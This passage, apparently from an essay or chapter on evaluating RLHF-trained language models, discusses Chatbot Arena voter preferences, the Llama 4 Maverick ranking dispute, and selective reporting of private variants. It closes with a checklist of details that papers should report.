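The safety scores in the Tülu experiments are a better sign that the Arena's voters want something different from what a developer may want. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. People testing a model's limits may also vote against refusals, and their votes may then teach a model to comply with everyone.

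### Llama 4 and private testing

The most public dispute over the Arena began in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised an Arena score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

The Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model had been customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its conversations for people to judge, and tightened their rules. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and one of its executives denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets. Because Meta didn't explain how the training of the two versions differed, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 2nd to 32nd was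 due to data. The case does show how much a model's reported result can differ from the one its users would get when the model is tuned for one group of judges.

Singh and colleagues then found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to the release. Companies could publish the best score and keep the others to themselves. This invites the winner's curse. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good variants had margins like that, the highest would come out about 20 points too high on average. (The paper's own simulation is hard to use, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants and another about 50 points for twenty.)

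The Arena's operators disputed much of the paper. They argued that a company that chooses to submit more variants isn't treating the others unfairly, but according to Singh and colleagues, some companies didn't know they could do this. The operators also objected that ArenaHard, with its fixed prompts and AI judge, isn't the Arena. This is correct, so the doubling of the win rate is only an estimate of what would happen with real voters. The researchers have a stake too, since several work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say openly that they began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing their own model to voters less often than others.

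Fresh votes after a release would remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from picking the variant the Arena's visitors like best, which matters more for distribution shift. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, not how well a model does in long, consequential tasks. The Arena's visitors may not even be typical users.

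### What a paper needs to report

Most of the disagreements above would be easier to settle if the papers gave the same few details. A reader who wants to compare two RLHF results needs to know:

- where the prompts came from at each stage of training and in the test, with the share from each source;
- which models wrote the answers in the preference data, and how far the final policy had moved from them;
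- who or what judged the answers, in training and in the test, and with what instructions;
- which model the policy and the preference model each started from, and their sizes;
- the score on every benchmark before and after each stage, with the exact prompt format, and the score of the untrained model with a good prompt;
- how many variants and repeated runs the developers tried, how they chose among them, and whether the model they tested is the one they released.
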